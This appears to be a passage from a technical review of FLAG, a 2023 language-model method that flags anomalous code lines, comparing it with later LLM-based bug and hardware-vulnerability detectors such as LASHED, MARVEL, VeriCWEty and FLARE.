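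EnSpec uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable code is to a statistical language model. For a line of *n* tokens, the usual formula is:

entropy = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(token, given the tokens before it)

FLAG's log probability uses the same formula without the minus sign, but FLAG applies it to the model's line, and EnSpec scores the programmer's.

FLAG and entropy scoring are similar in that both compare the programmer's tokens with the model's predictions. In auto-complete mode at temperature 0, the model always writes its most probable token, so its line matches the programmer's only if every token the programmer wrote was also the most probable one. Suppose the programmer wrote `<` where the model's most probable token was `<=`. FLAG records a one-character difference whether the model gave `<` a probability of 45% or 1%, whereas an entropy score would make the line look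 much more suspicious at 1%.

An advantage of FLAG is that it gives the developer an alternative version of the line to read. It can also use a model that returns only text, as gpt-3.5-turbo did, while an entropy score needs the model's probabilities for the existing code. FLAG's prompt can also include a comment from 40 lines earlier, which is much too far back for an n-gram model to use.

FLAG also needs no training of its own, because it uses OpenAI's models as supplied. Another earlier method used an LSTM, a type of neural network, trained on programs from Aizu Online Judge, a programming-exercise site with several million lines of code. The paper doesn't test Bugram or EnSpec on its 121 defects, so it doesn't show whether rewriting a line finds more bugs than scoring it.

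### Checking code against its comments

iComment turns comments into rules and checks the code against them. From a comment specifying that callers must hold a lock, for instance, such a tool could derive a rule and report any call made without the lock. A later tool, @tComment, does something similar for Java's documentation comments, but it produces random tests instead of fixed rules. In both cases a mismatch may mean that the comment is wrong and the code is fine.

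FLAG uses comments without first turning them into rules. In the array example, the prompt included the comment about out-of-bounds indexes, and the model wrote a condition that agreed with it. This lets FLAG use comments that would be hard to turn into a formal rule, but the developer can't see which comment, if any, led to a flag. When code violates an iComment rule, the developer can at least see which comment and code disagree.

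Another method from around the same time applied the rewriting idea to whole programs. Its developers had ChatGPT write several versions of a program, then ran them and the original on the same input. If the generated versions agreed with each other and the original gave a different answer, the input probably exposed a bug. Ahmad and colleagues object that such methods need test inputs. However, comparing outputs avoids FLAG's main source of false alarms, because programs that differ only in style produce the same output.

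### The 2025 journal version

The journal version appeared in *ACM Transactions on Design Automation of Electronic Systems*. UNSW Sydney's *Dr Hammond Pearce* page lists it as *FLAG: Finding Line Anomalies (in RTL code) with Generative AI*, with J. Ah-Kiow added as a fifth author. The 2023 title had "in code" instead of "in RTL code".

Two other papers by members of the group attribute features to FLAG that the 2023 method did not have. *LASHED* (Ahmad, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Flag-RTL that uses a parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts, to direct the model to particular parts of a file. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes FLAG as using log probabilities and embedding distances. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar content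 usually get similar numbers.

Both descriptions probably refer to the journal version, although the LASHED paper cites the 2023 preprint for Flag-RTL. Karri co-wrote all of these papers, so a simple misunderstanding is less likely.

A parser could automate the 2023 paper's suggestion of checking only the security-sensitive parts of a long file. But a parser works for one language and often fails on unfinished code, so Flag-RTL may have lost some of the flexibility claimed in that paper.

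It is less clear whether embeddings would help. Unlike edit distance, comparing embeddings might show that a line with a renamed variable still means the same thing. But the embeddings of `index < size` and `index <= size` might also be nearly identical, even though swapping one for the other can introduce a bug.

According to the LASHED paper, nobody had tried Flag-RTL, or the other two hardware tools it discusses, on unknown bugs.

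### What later tools ask the model to do

LineBreaker, first called WitheredLeaf, searches ordinary software. The other later tools in the table search hardware code. Santana, Gyaase and Zheng (2026) describe VerilogLAVD as related work in *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs*. Knechtel and colleagues review LASHED, MARVEL and VeriCWEty. The last comes from *VeriCWEty* (Basu Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

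| Tool | What the language model does | What else the tool uses |
|---|---|---|
| FLAG (2023) | Writes a replacement for each line | Fixed rules for comparing two lines |
| LineBreaker | Small models discard unlikely code, and a larger one examines the rest | Models of several sizes |
| LASHED | Picks out security-relevant signals, then judges warnings about them | Static analysis and descriptions of known weaknesses |
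| MARVEL | Several agents divide up the search | Static analysis, descriptions of weaknesses and similar past bugs |
| VerilogLAVD | Writes detection rules | A graph of the circuit's code and a program that applies the rules |
| VeriCWEty | Converts modules and single lines into embeddings | A classifier trained on labelled examples |

The published scores for these tools measure different things. FLAG's main score is its detection rate, while LASHED's is precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. A tool can have high precision but miss most bugs, or detect every bug with low precision by flagging every line.

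LineBreaker looks for code that is valid but uses the wrong name, such as a call to the wrong function. GPT-4 could find such bugs, but it tended to focus on code without them, and running it on all the code was expensive. The small models therefore reduce how much code the larger one has to process. In 154 popular Python and C projects, LineBreaker found 123 new flaws. Its developers submitted 69 fixes, and the projects' maintainers confirmed or merged 41 of them. The 2023 FLAG paper has no comparable result.

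### LASHED

FLAG's four original authors also wrote LASHED, which is more cautious than FLAG about using a model alone. LASHED says that the ability of language models to detect security bugs in circuit code "has yet to be proven", and that models produce many false positives without a separate check.

LASHED searches for one kind of weakness at a time. A language model receives the Verilog code and MITRE's description of the weakness, and lists the relevant signals, such as passwords or lock bits. A static analysis tool then checks those signals. For some weaknesses it looks for suspicious coding patterns, and for others it tries to prove a property, for example that a lock bit can't change when it should stay fixed. The model then reviews each warning, discards those it classifies as harmless and explains the rest.

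In one example, a chip's debugging port should compare a long secret with the user's input, but the code fills most of the value with zeros and uses only 32 bits of the input, few enough for an attacker to guess by trying every combination. The model listed the relevant signals, and the static tool reported the line because of how that line assembled the value. The paper prints only part of the model's explanation, and that part warns about unauthorised access in general without mentioning the 32 bits. As with FLAG, the tool can find the right line without identifying what is wrong with it.

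Ahmad and colleagues tested LASHED on four open-source chip designs and five kinds of weakness, using four versions of the prompt and two OpenAI models. The 160 runs produced 545 warnings, of which they judged 277 (51%) to be plausible weaknesses. In the best setup, which used GPT-4o, 35 of 40 warnings (87.5%) were plausible. With the same prompts, 32 of GPT-4o mini's 68 warnings were plausible.

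These judgements are less certain than FLAG's because they came from inspecting each warning by eye, and LASHED acknowledges that they could be wrong. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the four designs contain, so LASHED has no detection rate. The best setup was also chosen after the results were known, and the examples added to some prompts drew on one of the four designs, so the 87.5% may be somewhat too high.

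The results also varied greatly by type of weakness. All 45 warnings about access to debugging ports were plausible, compared with 15 of 53 about lock bits that software could change. For lock bits, the model kept mistaking ordinary control registers for locks, so the static tool tested properties the circuit was never meant to have.

Like FLAG's filtered rule, changes to the prompt reduced false warnings but also lost some plausible ones. The prompts without additions produced 80 plausible warnings and 103 false ones. Asking the model to reconsider its verdicts cut the false warnings to 55 and the plausible ones to 54. Giving it a worked example of the weakness was a better trade-off, with 69 false warnings and 76 plausible ones.

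For a chip designer, the biggest practical difference between LASHED and FLAG is the number of warnings to read. LASHED's best setup gave 40 warnings for all four designs, which have about 224,000 lines in total. If FLAG wrongly flagged 12% of those lines, its lowest overall rate in 2023, it would produce about 27,000 false alarms. LASHED gives so few warnings because it looks for only five kinds of weakness, and an expert has to choose or write the checks for each one. FLAG could in principle flag any kind of bug, including one that no catalogue lists.

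### Agents, rules and classifiers

MARVEL extends the combination of models and hardware tools by having a supervising agent delegate work to other agents. These include one that runs a linter (a tool that checks for suspicious coding patterns), one that looks for listed weaknesses and one that retrieves similar past bugs. The agents can look for different kinds of evidence, whereas FLAG relies on a single text comparison. The evaluation used a version of the OpenTitan chip design with known bugs, from a 2025 hacking competition.

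VerilogLAVD uses the model only to write rules before the search. An ordinary program then applies them to a graph of how the circuit's parts depend on each other, including over time. An expert can read and correct the rules, and the same rule always gives the same answer on the same code. Having the model write the rules removes some of the labour that FLAG was meant to avoid, but the tool can still find only what its rules describe. Santana and colleagues report that VerilogLAVD made models much better at detecting weaknesses, though the model had difficulty tracing problems over longer periods.

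Of the hardware tools, VeriCWEty gives the developer the output most like FLAG's, since it also points to individual lines. Basu Roy and colleagues argue that existing methods either miss weaknesses that depend on the code's meaning or can't locate them precisely. Their tool passes the code through a model trained on Verilog, takes an embedding for each module and each line, and gives these to a classifier. The classifier is trained to recognize weak code, whereas FLAG looks only for lines that the model would have written differently.

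In VeriCWEty, Knechtel and colleagues report 89% precision in identifying critical weaknesses and 96% accuracy in locating the line. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test lines were faulty. In a 100-line file with one bug, a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99% of lines correctly. The training labels came from a majority vote among several large models, so the classifier may learn the mistakes those models share. FLAG has a similar problem when its model repeats a programmer's bug.

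### Bug finding in late 2026

Developers can now give a whole codebase to a coding agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and use the results. FLAG's model received at most 100 lines around its target and couldn't run anything. An agent can follow a value from one file to another and write a test that makes the program fail, which is much stronger evidence of a bug than an unexpected line.

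Researchers are still working out how to measure how well language models find bugs. *PROBE* (October 2026) reports that frontier coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. This affects any test built from bugs that developers have already fixed, as FLAG's Python set was, because such a test counts a report of a real but unfixed bug as a false alarm. A low score could then mean that the agent is inaccurate or that the list of known bugs is incomplete.

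Asking a model directly for security weaknesses still produces false alarms, at least in hardware code. In 2024, Pearce co-wrote a paper titled *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason about Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. In 2026, Santana and colleagues tested Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot, on 32 small Verilog modules, of which 27 had a known weakness and 5 had none. Copilot reported at least one weakness in each of the 5 sound modules.

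Many of these reports recommended protections that the circuit did not need, such as lock bits or privilege checks. Copilot received no description of what each module was for, so it had little basis for judging whether a missing protection was a mistake. The procedure may also have encouraged false reports by giving Copilot checklists of weaknesses and asking it for problems. Five modules are too few to estimate an error rate, and another model might do better.

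Copilot did better on the modules that had weaknesses, often recognising the problem before it reached the checklist. The paper's overall success rate of 84% is a weaker result than it sounds, because it counts modules that passed a simulated test, in some cases after repair, and Copilot wrote the tests. Santana and colleagues call test writing Copilot's greatest weakness, since many of the tests did not properly check for the problem.

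A false report of this kind may take longer to rule out than one of FLAG's, because a developer can dismiss a flagged `} else {` at a glance but has to think about a plausible argument that a register needs a lock. However, a written argument gives the developer something to check, while FLAG doesn't explain its flags.

No one appears to have published a test of FLAG's line-by-line rewriting with current models. Recent work on finding suspicious lines has moved towards code written by language models, where software can save the probability of each token as the model produces it. *FLARE* (2026) trains a separate model to use these probabilities along with the code. Its training data contain 10,504 faulty solutions from 11 language models, each labelled with the first wrong token. This approach is similar to the trained classifier that FLAG proposed in 2023, but with far more bugs to learn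 from.

*FLARE* scores how suspicious each small unit of code is and gives each line the highest score of any unit in it. FLAG averages over the line, which can hide a single unlikely token. For example, if nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.05, the average log probability is about -0.31, well above FLAG's limit of -0.5.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also tries to locate faulty lines in generated code, and describes this as much harder than judging whether a whole answer is correct. It tests this on a mix of correct and incorrect programs, and separately on programs already known to be wrong. FLAG's 2023 tests used only programs known to be wrong, whereas a developer checking a new file doesn't know whether it contains a bug.
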